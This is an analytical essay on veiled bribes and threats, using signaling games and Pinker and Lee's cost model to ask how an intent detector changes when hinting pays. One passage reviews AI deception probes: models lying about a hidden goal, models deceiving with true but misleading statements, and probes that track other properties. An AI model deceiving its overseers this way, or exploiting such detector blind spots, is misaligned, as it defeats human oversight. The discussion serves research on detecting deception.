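# Veiled requests and threats when the hearer can partly detect intent

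## What is a veiled request, and what is an intent detector?

A veiled request has an innocent literal meaning, but the speaker uses it to ask for something he could get into trouble for requesting openly. Bribes, threats, sexual advances and requests for improper favours are often veiled. In the standard example, a police officer stops a driver for a traffic offence. The driver can silently accept the ticket, openly offer the officer fifty dollars, or try a veiled bribe. *The logic of indirect speech* (Pinker, Nowak and Lee, 2008) gives this example of a veiled bribe: "So maybe the best thing would be to take care of it here."

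The driver does not know what sort of officer he is talking to. A corrupt officer will take the money if he understands the offer, while an honest one may arrest the driver for attempted bribery. In *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, Lee and Pinker (2010) call the corrupt officer a cooperator and the honest one an antagonist, because the labels are defined from the speaker's point of view. A cooperator will grant the request if he understands it, and an antagonist will punish it if he can do so without too much risk to himself. The share of antagonists among all the hearers the speaker might meet is q.

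The officer doesn't know the driver's intent either. A driver who makes the remark because he wants to bribe is a requester, and one who makes it because he wants to pay the fine on the spot and skip the paperwork is an innocent speaker. Pinker and colleagues treat the existence of innocent speakers as part of what makes a remark indirect. If nobody ever made the remark innocently, it would just be an open offer in odd wording.

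Some indirect requests are not veiled in this sense. "Can you pass the salt?" is literally a question about ability, but everyone hears the request and nobody would want to disown it. A veiled request must be deniable. Lee and Pinker argue that deniability requires defeasibility, which means that the speaker can take back the hidden meaning without contradicting himself. For example, someone who says that some men are chauvinists suggests that others are not, but he can cancel the suggestion by adding that in fact all are. They argue that deniability also requires the speaker to have a selfish reason to cancel the meaning in front of an antagonist and to let it stand in front of a cooperator.

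In *Gricean insinuation and the fake one-way mirror effect*, Witek (2024) discusses the philosopher P. F. Strawson's view that the audience of an insinuation should suspect the speaker's intention but not be sure of it. Witek finds this inadequate because it implies that the driver does not communicate an offer, yet the corrupt officer understands the offer. He also points out that a hearer can firmly disbelieve a denial without being able to disprove it. Any evidence about the speaker's intent will therefore affect what the hearer believes before it affects what the hearer can prove.

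### The signaling game

Game theorists have a standard tool for encounters like this one, the signaling game. It has a sender and a receiver. The sender knows something that the receiver does not, his type, which here is whether or not he wants to bribe. He chooses a message. The receiver hears it, forms a belief about the sender's type and picks an action, and the payoffs to both depend on the type and the action. (In the bribery case the officer has a private type as well, corrupt or honest.)

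The receiver forms his belief by Bayes' rule, which is easiest to follow by counting. Take some invented numbers. An officer stops 200 drivers, of whom 40 would like to bribe him, so before anyone speaks the chance that a given driver is a would-be briber is 20%. All 40 of them make the remark about taking care of it here. A quarter of the other 160 drivers, which is also 40 people, make it innocently. The officer hears the remark 80 times, and 40 of those times it comes from a requester, so when he hears it he should put the chance of a bribe at 50%. In symbols, if p is the share of would-be bribers among all drivers, and s and t are the probabilities that a would-be briber and any other driver make the remark, then

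π = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·t) = 0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.5.

The result, π, is the base rate: the share of requesters among all who utter the ambiguous words.

The types are pooling when they all send the same message. If all 200 drivers make the remark, the officer learns nothing from it, and his belief stays at 20%. If the 40 would-be bribers make the remark and the other 160 drivers say nothing, the types are separating, meaning that each type sends its own message, and an officer who hears the remark is certain of the driver's intent. The example with the 80 speakers falls between these two cases and is called partially separating. A requester needs some pooling, because the officer would be certain if no innocent drivers made the remark.

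Then comes the action. Lee and Pinker imagine a corrupt officer who accepts the bribe once he is 80% sure that the driver is offering one, and an honest officer who makes an arrest only at 99%. At a belief of 50% neither of them would move. (The gap between the two thresholds is what makes hinting pay, given suitable fines and bribes.)

An equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. Each type of sender sends the message that is best for him, given how the receiver will respond. The receiver takes the action that is best for him, given his beliefs, and those beliefs follow Bayes' rule for every message that some type sends. For a message that no type sends, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero, so the definition does not restrict what the receiver believes after seeing it.

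Separation is hard to sustain when one player profits from the other's mistakes. In *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018) study a game in which the sender always gains when the receiver guesses his type wrongly, and they note that it has no separating equilibrium. The driver's interests are more mixed, because he wants a corrupt officer to guess right and an honest one to stay unsure.

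### Two error rates

So far the officer has had only the words to go on, but he may also notice a tremor in the voice or a banknote folded behind the licence, and software could conceivably listen in. An intent detector is any source of evidence, apart from the words, about what the speaker meant. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that it either gives an alarm or does not. Pawlick and colleagues add such a detector to the signaling game, between the message and the action, and note that it can represent either a technology or the cues that a deceptive speaker gives off.

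Two numbers describe the detector. The true-positive rate, β, is the probability of an alarm when the speaker intends the hidden request. The false-positive rate, α, is the probability of an alarm when the speaker is innocent. One can assume that β is at least as large as α, because otherwise the hearer could treat silence as an alarm and an alarm as silence.

The officer now applies Bayes' rule a second time, to the alarm. This step is simplest in odds, where a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1 and a probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1:

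odds after an alarm = π/(1 − π) × β/α

odds after no alarm = π/(1 − π) × (1 − β)/(1 − α)

The factor β/α is the likelihood ratio of an alarm, which is how many times more likely a requester is to set it off than an innocent speaker. If β is 0.8 and α is 0.1, the ratio is 8. Of the 40 requesters in the example, 32 set off the alarm, as do 4 of the 40 innocent speakers. After an alarm, the officer's belief that the speaker is a requester rises from 50% to 32 in 36, about 89%. After no alarm, it falls to 8 in 44, about 18%. From a base rate of 20%, the same alarm would raise his belief only to 67%. Under the thresholds that Lee and Pinker imagine, 89% is enough for a corrupt officer to take the money but well short of what an honest one needs to make an arrest. So in this example, if both kinds of officer have the detector, an alarm helps the requester.

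The alarm and its absence each have their own ratio, so a single accuracy figure leaves out most of what a hearer needs. Each detector below is right 90% of the time when half the speakers are requesters.

| Detector | β | α | β/α | Belief after an alarm | Belief after no alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative | 0.81 | 0.01 | 81 | 98.8% | 16.1% |
| Equal error rates | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 90.0% | 10.0% |
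| Aggressive | 0.99 | 0.19 | 5.2 | 83.9% | 1.2% |

Pawlick and colleagues call a detector conservative when β is below 1 − α and aggressive when it is above. An honest officer with a strict standard would want the conservative detector, because its alarms are close to conclusive. Someone who wants to clear the innocent would want the aggressive one, because when it gives no alarm there is almost no reason left to suspect the speaker. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when requesters are rare. If only one speaker in ten is a requester, a detector that never gives an alarm is 90% accurate, even though it catches none of them.

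The person who runs a detector can often choose between such profiles, because many detectors produce a score and someone must set the threshold at which the alarm sounds. Suppose that innocent speakers' scores follow a bell curve around 0 and requesters' scores follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at 1, the alarm sounds for 84% of requesters and 16% of innocent speakers, a ratio of about 5. At a threshold of 2, the rates are 50% and 2.3%, so the ratio rises to 22, but half the requesters go undetected. At 0, the rates are 98% and 50%, so the ratio is only about 2 and an alarm is weak evidence of a request. The detector's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots β against α for every possible threshold. Moving the threshold moves the detector along this curve, so β and α rise or fall together. Getting a higher β at the same α requires evidence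 that separates the two bell curves further.

The effect of a noisy detector on hinting falls between two bodies of theory. In the strategic-speaker model of Pinker, Nowak and Lee, nobody can prove the driver's intent. In economists' models of verifiable disclosure, a sender may keep silent but cannot get away with a false statement. Pawlick and colleagues point out that a detector that goes off at random leaves a game in which messages carry no direct penalty and cannot be checked, while a perfect detector leaves verifiable disclosure.

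### Lies, meaning and resolve

The two rates mean little without specifying what the detector is meant to detect. It might detect whether a statement is false, what the speaker meant by it, or whether he would act on it. These are easy to confuse, and much of the existing work concerns falsehood. In the game studied by Pawlick and colleagues, the probability of an alarm depends on whether the message matches the sender's type, so their detector detects lies. Their mathematics applies to hints only if one redefines a hit.

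The redefinition matters because a veiled request need not contain a lie for a lie detector to find. The driver may sincerely think that taking care of it here would be best. In the version Witek discusses, the driver asks whether there is any way to settle the matter right now, and a question cannot be false.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) train probes to catch statements that an AI language model believes to be false. The probes are classifiers that take the model's internal activations as input. In one test, two models deny having the same hidden goal; one is lying and the other is honest. The probe catches 94% of the lies and gives false alarms on 3% of the honest denials, so an alarm is strong evidence of lying, with a likelihood ratio of about 31. But Hollinsworth and colleagues say that they do not aim to detect deceptive intent, or statements that mislead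 while being true. If a detector responded only to falsehood, it would give alarms on a literally true hint at the same low rate for requesters and innocent speakers, and its likelihood ratio would be 1. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, challenges the assumption that deceiving and lying coincide, and finds that some language models reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false.

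One way to give a lie detector a statement to assess is to ask a direct question. If the officer asks, "Are you offering me a bribe?" and the requester says no, the requester has made a false statement. Hollinsworth and colleagues similarly append a follow-up question, such as whether the model answered accurately, and score the reply. This helps only if the speaker gives a straight answer, and a speaker who has just hinted may well reply with another vague but true statement.

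A detector for veiled requests has to identify what the speaker means. A true positive is an alarm when the speaker intends the hidden request, whether or not his words are true, and a false positive is an alarm when he does not intend it. Measuring β and α for such a detector is difficult. Smith and Chughtai (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector*, stress that testing requires unambiguous examples of both honesty and deception. With hints, the words are the same whether or not the speaker intends a request. Only the speaker knows which is the case, and some speakers have good reason not to tell.

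A detector may respond to something other than what it is named for. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes for truth, lying or deception on cases that separate truth from some other property. In one set of cases, the correct answer to a sum broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. All eight probes failed at least one of the paper's three tests, and many seemed to track properties such as obedience to instructions or how likely the response was. Similarly, a detector meant to identify a driver's intent at the roadside might instead respond to nervousness, which many innocent drivers feel around the police.

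Resolve, or whether the speaker would follow through, is also separate from meaning, and threats show this most clearly. A racketeer tells a shopkeeper that he has a nice store and that it would be a shame if something happened to it. The remark may contain nothing false, but a detector of meaning should still give an alarm, because the racketeer intends a threat. Whether he would really burn the store down is a different question, since a bluffer would mean the same thing by those words. Lee and Pinker note that the target of a threat may defy it to put the onus on the threatener to carry it out. A shopkeeper considering this already knows what the racketeer meant, and would get more use from evidence about the racketeer's resolve. Likewise, the driver at the roadside can mean his offer when he makes it and still drive off without paying.

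## Why does indirect speech pay when the hearer has no detector?

Suppose the officer has only the driver's words to go on. In Pinker and colleagues' simple model of this case, the driver wants to minimize his expected cost. That cost depends on q, the share of officers who are honest, and on the costs of the bribe (c0), the ticket (c1) and an arrest for bribery (c2). The ticket must cost more than the bribe, or the driver would never gain by bribing, and an arrest must cost more than the ticket, or he would always gain by trying.

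### An open bribe or silence

A driver who says nothing pays c1 whichever officer he meets. A driver who openly offers money pays c0 if the officer is corrupt and c2 if he is honest, so his expected cost is

open bribe: q·c2 + (1 − q)·c0

The two options cost the same when this equals c1. Collecting the terms in q gives q·(c2 − c0) = c1 − c0, so the cut-off is

q = (c1 − c0) / (c2 − c0)

Below the cut-off the driver should make the offer, and above it he should keep quiet.

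Suppose a bribe costs $50, a ticket costs $200 and an arrest costs $2,000 in fines and trouble. An open bribe then costs more on average than silence if more than about 7.7% of officers (150/1,950) are honest. If 10% are honest, silence costs $200 and an open bribe costs an average of 0.1 × 2,000 + 0.9 × 50 = $245, so the driver is better off taking the ticket.

The gain-to-risk ratio, R, gives the same comparison. The driver meets a corrupt officer 90% of the time, and an open bribe then saves him $150, for an expected gain of $135. He meets an honest officer 10% of the time, and the bribe then costs him an extra $1,800, for an expected loss of $180. R is therefore 135/180 = 0.75. An open bribe beats silence when R is above 1, which happens exactly when q is below the cut-off.

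### When a hint does better than both

Pinker and colleagues place hints on a scale of directness. The most direct option is a plain conditional offer to pay the officer if he lets the driver go. A leading question about taking care of the matter here is less direct, and a remark about having learned one's lesson is even less so. The more direct the words, the higher the probability p that an officer treats them as a bribe and acts, by taking the money or arresting the driver.

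Suppose first that corrupt and honest officers respond to any given wording with the same p. If the officer doesn't act, the driver gets his ticket. His expected cost is

q·[p·c2 + (1 − p)·c1] + (1 − q)·[p·c0 + (1 − p)·c1] = c1 + p·[q·c2 + (1 − q)·c0 − c1]

The last bracket is the cost of an open bribe minus the cost of silence, and it doesn't depend on p. In the example it is $45, so a wording that officers act on half the time costs $222.50, halfway between silence and an open bribe. The driver should say nothing (p = 0) if the bracket is positive and offer the bribe openly (p = 1) if it is negative. A hint is never better than both, because a hint that halves his chance of arrest also halves the chance of the bribe succeeding.

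Pinker and colleagues present this result for officers whose response rises in a straight line with directness. The algebra shows that the straight line isn't needed as long as both kinds of officer share the same response, and Lee and Pinker state the result in that more general form. (If the two responses differ but both are straight lines, the driver's cost is still a straight line in directness, so one of the extremes is still at least as good as any hint.)

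Now suppose that each kind of officer has a threshold, and that the corrupt officer's is lower. There is then a range of wordings direct enough for a corrupt officer to take the money but not direct enough for an honest one to make an arrest. A hint in this range costs

hint: q·c1 + (1 − q)·c0 = 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 50 = $65

This is less than a third of the cost of silence. The hint is $135 better than silence with a corrupt officer and $180 better than an open bribe with an honest one. Both advantages count for any q between 0 and 1, so if such a hint is available, it is the best option whatever the share of honest officers, and the 7.7% cut-off no longer matters.

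That strong conclusion assumes an ideal hint, which every corrupt officer understands and no honest officer acts on. Pinker and colleagues do not work through the case where corrupt officers miss some hints, but their general formula covers it. Let u be the comprehension rate, the probability that a corrupt officer understands the hint. The hint then costs c1 − u·(1 − q)·(c1 − c0). This is less than the cost of silence for any u above zero, because a driver whose hint goes unnoticed just gets the ticket he would have got anyway. But where honest officers are rare, a hint that often fails can cost more than an open bribe. If only 2% of officers are honest, an open bribe costs $89, and about 76% of corrupt officers have to understand a hint for it to cost less.

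The other half of the assumption, that no honest officer acts on a hint, can be relaxed too. Pinker and colleagues note that the thresholds need not be sharp. The response of each kind of officer can rise gradually, in an S-shaped curve, and thresholds can vary between officers. The result requires corrupt officers to respond more readily than honest ones over a good part of the scale. The table below uses the same three prices and invented response rates to show the driver's expected cost for five wordings.

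| Wording | Corrupt officer accepts | Honest officer arrests | Cost if 1% are honest | Cost if 10% are honest | Cost if 30% are honest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silence | 0% | 0% | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Vague hint | 50% | 1% | $126 | $134 | $153 |
| Clear hint | 90% | 10% | $68 | $97 | $160 |
| Thinly veiled offer | 99% | 60% | $64 | $174 | $420 |
| Open bribe | 100% | 100% | $70 | $245 | $635 |

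Some form of hint is cheapest in every column, but the cheapest hint gets vaguer as the share of honest officers rises. With these response rates, silence is cheapest only when more than about 81% of officers are honest.

A driver can also become more direct in steps. Pinker and colleagues imagine a driver who first remarks on the beautiful morning, then mentions his respect for officers who do their duty, asks about contributing to the policemen's benevolent association, and finally wonders about avoiding the paperwork. He can stop at any point if the officer's face hardens.

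### Why the honest officer needs a stronger hint

This argument depends on the corrupt officer accepting some offers for which the honest officer wouldn't arrest the driver. It isn't obvious why the two should differ in this way, since both hear the same words and may be equally sure what the driver meant.

Pinker and colleagues answer that some innocent drivers say the same things, so an arrest based on a hint might fail. A failed arrest can expose the officer to a charge of false arrest and his department to punitive damages, and Lee and Pinker add the extra paperwork. How sure an honest officer needs to be before making an arrest therefore depends on how many innocent drivers talk this way and on what he stands to gain or lose. The corrupt officer instead weighs the size of the bribe, the chance that the driver is part of a sting operation, and the penalty for taking bribes. Pinker and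 colleagues conclude that the two officers' response curves are unlikely to have the same shape.

This argument establishes less than the model needs. Hinting helps the driver only if the curves differ in a particular direction, with the corrupt officer accepting a vaguer offer than the honest officer would arrest for. But a corrupt officer who worries about stings has good reason to wait for a more explicit offer, or to refuse all bribes from strangers. If his threshold rose above the honest officer's, a wording between the two would get the driver arrested by honest officers and ticketed by corrupt ones. In the example, the expected cost would be 0.1 × 2,000 + 0.9 × 200 = $380, which is worse than an open bribe. The advantage of hinting therefore depends on local facts about courts, police departments and anti-corruption units, not just on vague language, and it could disappear if those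 facts changed.

The model also takes the officers' response curves as given, so only the driver chooses. It gives the best wording against those responses, but it can't show whether officers would still respond the same way once they knew how drivers talk.

### Penalties outside the law

People also hint when they face no legal risk. Pinker and colleagues discuss a magazine writer assigned to bribe his way to a table at popular restaurants without a reservation. Nobody goes to prison for bribing a maître d', but the writer was very anxious about being turned down, and he made his offers indirectly. For instance, he said he was wondering whether there might be a cancellation.

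The explanation draws on anthropologist Alan Fiske's theory of relationships, in which people deal with each other according to a few distinct models. Family and close friends share freely, superiors take or assign what they like, and acquaintances trade favours on equal terms. Behaviour that is fine under one model can be offensive under another. For example, a guest who offers to pay his host after a dinner party is being crass. Similarly, a maître d' normally has authority over diners and seats them as he pleases, but a diner who offers him money is proposing a trade, in which the maître d' would owe him a table. If the maître d' doesn't want that relationship, the offer is embarrassing.

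The table of payoffs then has the same form as the driver's. The long wait takes the place of the ticket, and embarrassment takes the place of the arrest. Lee and Pinker also give a reason for the gap in thresholds. An honest maître d' who loudly rejects a bribe risks losing the customer, and perhaps some onlookers, if the diner convincingly protests his innocence. In private life there may be no such cost, so they look for a more general reason. Rebuffing someone openly forces both sides to acknowledge the breach, and people who have to go on working together or being friends may prefer to let an ambiguous remark pass. (Pinker and colleagues also argue that open words create common knowledge, which would give people a reason to hint even when both sides know perfectly well what is meant.)

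This extension makes the theory apply to much more of ordinary life, but also makes it harder to test. We can't look up the size of an embarrassment as we can the price of a ticket, so if someone hints when speaking plainly would be better financially, we can always suppose that the embarrassment was large enough to explain the hint.

### Do people choose their words this way?

Lee and Pinker tested the bribery model with a questionnaire. Of the 51 Harvard undergraduates who started it, 26 finished, and the analysis used 23. The participants imagined driving through a fictitious former Soviet republic where the police stop drivers on false charges of speeding. The route crossed eight counties, which combined four shares of honest officers, from none to all, with two ticket costs. The ratio of bribe to ticket to fine for bribery was 1 : 9 : 10 in half the counties and 1 : 2 : 10 in the other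 half. By the formula above, the cut-off for an open bribe is 89% honest officers in the first case and 11% in the second.

In each county, participants divided 100 points among four things the driver might say, ranging from an apology with a promise that he had learned his lesson to an open offer of fifty dollars. Lee and Pinker scored the wordings from 1 to 4 and used the average as a measure of directness. As the model predicts, participants favoured vaguer wordings when more officers were honest and more direct ones when the ticket was relatively expensive. The first effect was very clear (the t statistics for the three levels above zero were 4.8, 14.3 and 15.9), but the second only just reached significance (t = 2.19, p < .05). This difference is a little awkward for the theory, because the change in ticket cost multiplies the gain-to-risk ratio by 64 and so should have a large effect.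 Participants seem to have given more thought to the officers' honesty than to the prices.

The questionnaire also asked how likely each kind of officer was to act on each wording. For all three indirect wordings, participants thought a corrupt officer was more likely to accept than an honest officer was to make an arrest (p < .01). They expected the open offer to lead to a deal or an arrest every time. This was the more important test, because Lee and Pinker say the theory would be falsified if people who favour hints saw no such difference between the officers.

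Before the eight counties, participants had four practice encounters in which the feedback on their wording followed the theory's predictions. Lee and Pinker point out that the practice wordings were different and that nobody told participants to attend to directness. Still, the experiment is stronger evidence that people can apply the logic once they know the payoffs than that they do so unprompted.

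Many participants stayed fairly vague even in counties with no honest officers, where a driver has no arrest to fear and an open offer is the surest way to be understood. This tendency was so strong in pilot tests that Lee and Pinker revised the story to have the driver meet the officer off duty in a bar the night before. They attribute the remaining vagueness to the emotional discomfort of treating an officer with authority as someone whose services are for sale.

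In a further experiment, 31 undergraduates read three stories, in which a driver offered an officer a bribe, someone made a sexual advance, and a professor made a veiled threat. Each story ended with one of four wordings, and participants judged what the characters would think. When the wording was more direct, they expected the hearer to be surer of its hidden meaning, and they thought it more likely that a jury would convict the driver or a disciplinary board would punish the professor. All but one participant said the officer would be 100% certain of the meaning after an open bribe, and the median answer was 99% after the thinly veiled offer to "take care of this here".

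Lee and Pinker read that single percentage point as a sign that people treat open speech as a separate category. This reading calls for some caution, because the answer sheet offered seven set choices, with "virtually certain" at 99% next to "absolutely certain" at 100%. The 99% figure also matters for the bribery model. If an officer is 99% sure what the driver meant, the driver can hardly be relying on the officer's doubts, so he is relying on what the officer is prepared to do about it.

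Lee and Pinker had also predicted that a hint's meaning would become less certain as it passed along a chain of gossip. But in the story of the sexual advance, participants thought the woman's friend, who only heard about the remark later, would be more certain of its meaning than the woman herself. Lee and Pinker say their test does not depend on explaining this result, since open speech still left nobody in doubt. Even so, the result should worry anyone who hints to protect his reputation with third parties.

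Lee and Pinker checked that the gap in thresholds exists without legal penalties by giving a version of the same story to 83 people recruited online. Michael drives his colleague Lisa home after dinner and makes a remark as they pass his flat. Participants judged how likely Lisa would be to accept if she were attracted to him, and how likely she would be to rebuff him, shun him and gossip about him if she were offended. For every indirect wording, they thought Lisa was more likely to accept if attracted than to become openly hostile if offended (p < .001).

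These are all judgments about imaginary people, whereas participants in *What happens in vagueness* (Massenkoff, DeScioli, Thomas and Pinker, 2025) did the scheming themselves. In its economic game, a schemer and an accomplice can coordinate to take money from a third player, the mark, and a fourth player, the cop, sometimes watches. In the first experiment, schemers were more likely to send the accomplice a vague message, "Some things are better left unsaid", when the cop was watching. In the second, schemers wrote their own messages, which were also vaguer when the cop was watching. Vague messages were effective at recruiting the accomplice in both experiments.

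That second finding bears on the comprehension rate. The message in the first experiment contains no literal proposal, yet accomplices usually went along with it. The game gave them an obvious thing to conspire about, which must have made the message much easier to interpret than a stray remark at the roadside. The source of danger also differs. The driver doesn't know whether he is talking to a friend or an enemy, whereas the schemer is addressing a possible ally while an enemy listens. The same logic applies because both speakers need words that an ally will act on and an enemy won't. But the experiments in *What happens in vagueness* are better evidence that people become vague when someone might punish them than that they do so because they are unsure of the person they are addressing.

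### Is it just politeness?

The main rival explanation is politeness theory, developed by the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson. In this theory, a request threatens the hearer's "face", meaning their claim to approval and autonomy. The threat grows with the hearer's power over the speaker, the social distance between them and the size of the imposition. Speakers respond to a greater threat with more politeness, and the off-record hint is the most polite way to make a request. Deniability here spares the hearer an imposition, whereas in the strategic account it protects the speaker from the hearer.

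Lee and Pinker tested the two accounts against each other in an online experiment that 114 people completed. In one story, a new employee at a finance firm needs help with a statistical analysis. Its eight versions varied whether he asks a supervisor or another newcomer, whether that person is an old roommate or a near stranger, and whether the help would take a few minutes or more than three hours. The other stories were the bribe, the sexual advance and the professor's threat. For each story, participants chose which of five wordings the speaker would come closest to using. One wording was blunt, two were polite but direct, and two were indirect.

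A deferential but explicit request was the most popular choice in all eight versions of the favour story, and its share rose from 34% in the least demanding to 60% in the most demanding. Hints got between 21% and 34%. If hints were the extreme form of politeness, people would have switched to them as the favour became more demanding. In the other stories, 91% of participants chose a hint for the sexual advance, 86% for the threat and 58% for the bribe. Greater threats to face don't seem to explain the difference. Participants rated Michael and Lisa as much closer socially and much more equal in power than the employee and his superior, a near stranger, yet they overwhelmingly expected Michael to hint.

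This is good evidence that power, distance and imposition do not fully explain indirectness, but weaker evidence that uncertainty about the hearer explains the rest. The bribe, the threat and the advance differ from the request for help in several ways, and the bribe and the threat are also improper whoever hears them. Lee and Pinker's direct evidence for uncertainty is that participants often answered "don't know" when asked how much of an imposition the request would be. For the advance 48% did so, and for the threat 19%, compared with 2% to 8% for the request for help. But the figure was only 12% for the bribe, which is the theory's standard example, and more participants expected the speaker to be direct about the bribe (42%) than about the threat (14%) or the advance (9%).

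Politeness theory can also explain the remaining result from the bribery questionnaire. A driver who stays vague with an officer he knows to be corrupt might be embarrassed to propose a trade to someone in authority, as Lee and Pinker suggest, but he might equally be showing deference to someone with power over him, as Brown and Levinson would expect. The two theories are compatible on this point, since a speaker could easily have both motives.

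Another criticism concerns cooperation. The philosopher Paul Grice held that people interpret each other by assuming that the speaker is contributing cooperatively to the conversation, and Pinker and colleagues present veiled bribes as a problem for theories built on that idea. Monaco's *Insinuations, Indirect Speech Acts, and Deniability* relates a reply by the linguist Marina Terkourafi, who distinguishes cooperating to be understood from cooperating towards a shared goal. A driver and an honest officer want different things, but the driver's hint works only if the officer assumes it is relevant and infers what the driver means.

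Terkourafi seems to be right, and the model supports her. If hearers stopped cooperating in her first sense, the comprehension rate would fall to zero and hinting would be worth no more than silence. But what the driver stands to lose would not change, because it depends only on what the officer does once he has understood. In an earlier statement of the theory, in 2007, Pinker claimed only that theories of conversation based on cooperation need to be supplemented, which Terkourafi's distinction does not contradict.

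The strategic account, as Monaco reads it, requires anyone who insinuates something to intend to deny it if the hearer turns out to be hostile. He argues that people sometimes choose deniable words with no such plan. He may well be right about the definition of insinuation, but the cost calculation doesn't depend on the speaker's intention. Lee and Pinker say that the driver need not be aware of the rationale behind his choice of words. A driver who hints out of habit, and would be too flustered to deny anything, still pays $65 on average if honest officers let his remark pass.

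## How accurate must the detector be before veiling stops paying?

Now suppose that honest officers have an intent detector. A driver who hints at a bribe sets it off with probability β. We assume for now that an honest officer arrests him after every alarm and writes him a ticket otherwise. Whether that policy is practical depends partly on the false-positive rate α, the probability that an innocent driver sets off the detector. Under the policy, though, α doesn't affect a driver who intends a bribe. Corrupt officers don't have the detector yet, and they understand the hint with probability u.

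Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Logic of Indirect Speech (Part One)* (2013) notes that the simplest version of the bribery model leaves out both of these probabilities. The general formula of Pinker and colleagues can include them. The conditions below use that formula to extend their model and are not published results.

### The cost of a hint

The driver's expected costs are now

silence: c1

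open request: q·c2 + (1 − q)·c0

veiled request: q·[β·c2 + (1 − β)·c1] + (1 − q)·[u·c0 + (1 − u)·c1]

Only the veiled request depends on β, because an honest officer doesn't need a detector to recognize an open offer, and we assume he can't arrest a driver who says nothing.

It is easier to compare these costs by measuring them from the price of the ticket. Let G = (1 − q)(c1 − c0), which is the driver's expected gain if every corrupt officer understands him, and let L = q(c2 − c1), which is his expected loss if every honest officer arrests him. The costs become

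silence: c1

open request: c1 − G + L

veiled request: c1 − u·G + β·L

An open request brings the whole gain and the whole loss, while a hint brings a fraction u of the gain and a fraction β of the loss. The gain-to-risk ratio is

R = G/L = (1 − q)(c1 − c0) / [q(c2 − c1)]

A hint costs less than silence when β·L is less than u·G. Dividing by L gives the first condition:

veiling beats silence when β < uR

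A hint costs less than an open request when β·L − u·G is less than L − G, which gives the second:

veiling beats an open request when β < 1 − (1 − u)R

Both conditions follow from the same rule. More direct words are worth using if they raise the chance of arrest by an honest officer by less than R times as much as they raise the chance that a corrupt one understands. Moving from silence to a hint raises the chance of arrest by β and the chance of being understood by u, and moving from a hint to an open request raises them by 1 − β and 1 − u.

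The value of R determines which condition fails first as the detector improves. If R is below 1, uR is less than u and 1 − (1 − u)R is greater than u, so a rising β reaches uR first, and the driver then does better to say nothing. If R is above 1, β reaches 1 − (1 − u)R first, and he then does better to offer the bribe openly.

In both cases, hinting has lost its advantage by the time β reaches u. If, for example, honest officers catch 80% of hints and corrupt officers understand 80%, both kinds of officer respond to a hint at the same rate. The cost of hinting is then between the costs of silence and an open bribe, as in the model without a detector, so at least one of those options is as good as hinting or better.

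### Silence in one district, open bribes in another

Suppose 10% of officers are honest in one police district and 5% in another. In both districts, a bribe costs $50, a ticket $200 and an arrest $2,000, as before, and corrupt officers understand 80% of hints.

In the first district, as before, G is $135, L is $180, R is 0.75 and an open bribe costs $245. A hint costs 200 − 0.8 × 135 + 180β, or 92 + 180β dollars, which reaches the $200 cost of silence at β = 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Above that, the driver should stay silent, even though a hint still costs less than an open bribe until β = 0.85.

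In the second district, G is $142.50 and L is $90, so R is about 1.58. An open bribe costs $147.50, which is less than silence costs. A hint costs 86 + 90β dollars, which equals the cost of an open bribe at β = 1 − 0.2 × 1.58, or about 0.68. Even a perfect detector would raise the cost of a hint only to $176, so the driver never has a reason to keep quiet.

| β | Hint, 10% honest | Best choice | Hint, 5% honest | Best choice |
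| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $92 | Hint | $86 | Hint |
| 0.2 | $128 | Hint | $104 | Hint |
| 0.4 | $164 | Hint | $122 | Hint |
| 0.6 | $200 | Hint or silence | $140 | Hint |
| 0.7 | $218 | Silence | $149 | Open bribe |
| 0.8 | $236 | Silence | $158 | Open bribe |
| 1 | $272 | Silence | $176 | Open bribe |

When a better detector makes drivers switch to open bribes, officers take more bribes. While drivers in the second district hint, 76% of their attempts succeed (0.95 × 0.8). Once they offer money openly, every corrupt officer understands them and 95% of attempts succeed. Arrests also rise, from about 3.4% of attempts just before the switch to 5% after it.

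This would be easy to test with a version of the bribery questionnaire that Lee and Pinker gave to students. Participants who learned that honest officers had a good detector should choose more direct wordings than other participants in places where R is above 1, which would be surprising, and fall back on apologies where R is below 1.

A detector doesn't have to be very good to reach these thresholds. In the earlier example of two overlapping bell curves, an alarm set at a score of 1.75 catches 60% of requesters and goes off for 4% of innocent speakers. Set at 1.52, it catches 68% and goes off for about 6%. These figures look so favourable to the detector largely because we assumed that officers punish everyone who sets off the alarm.

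A driver who is unsure how good the detector is can use his average estimate, because the expected loss from a hint rises linearly with β. If half the honest officers have a detector that catches 90% of requesters and the other half have none, the driver should act as if β were 0.45, so he should keep hinting in both districts. If an honest officer acts on only half of his alarms, a perfect detector has the same effect as one with a β of 0.5 whose alarms always lead to an arrest.

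### What moves the thresholds

A heavier penalty for bribery makes hinting less attractive when R is below 1, because the driver's alternative is silence, which the penalty doesn't affect. When R is above 1, the alternative is an open bribe, and a heavier penalty makes hinting relatively more attractive because it worsens the open bribe faster than the hint. For several penalties and shares of honest officers, the table below gives the β at which hinting stops being the driver's best option, with u still at 0.8.

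| Honest officers | Cost of an arrest | R | Hinting stops paying at β | Driver turns to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $1,000 | 1.69 | 0.66 | Open bribe |
| 10% | $1,550 | 1.00 | 0.80 | Either |
| 10% | $2,000 | 0.75 | 0.60 | Silence |
| 10% | $4,000 | 0.36 | 0.28 | Silence |
| 2% | $2,000 | 4.08 | 0.18 | Open bribe |
| 5% | $2,000 | 1.58 | 0.68 | Open bribe |
| 7.7% | $2,000 | 1.00 | 0.80 | Either |
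| 20% | $2,000 | 0.33 | 0.27 | Silence |
| 30% | $2,000 | 0.19 | 0.16 | Silence |

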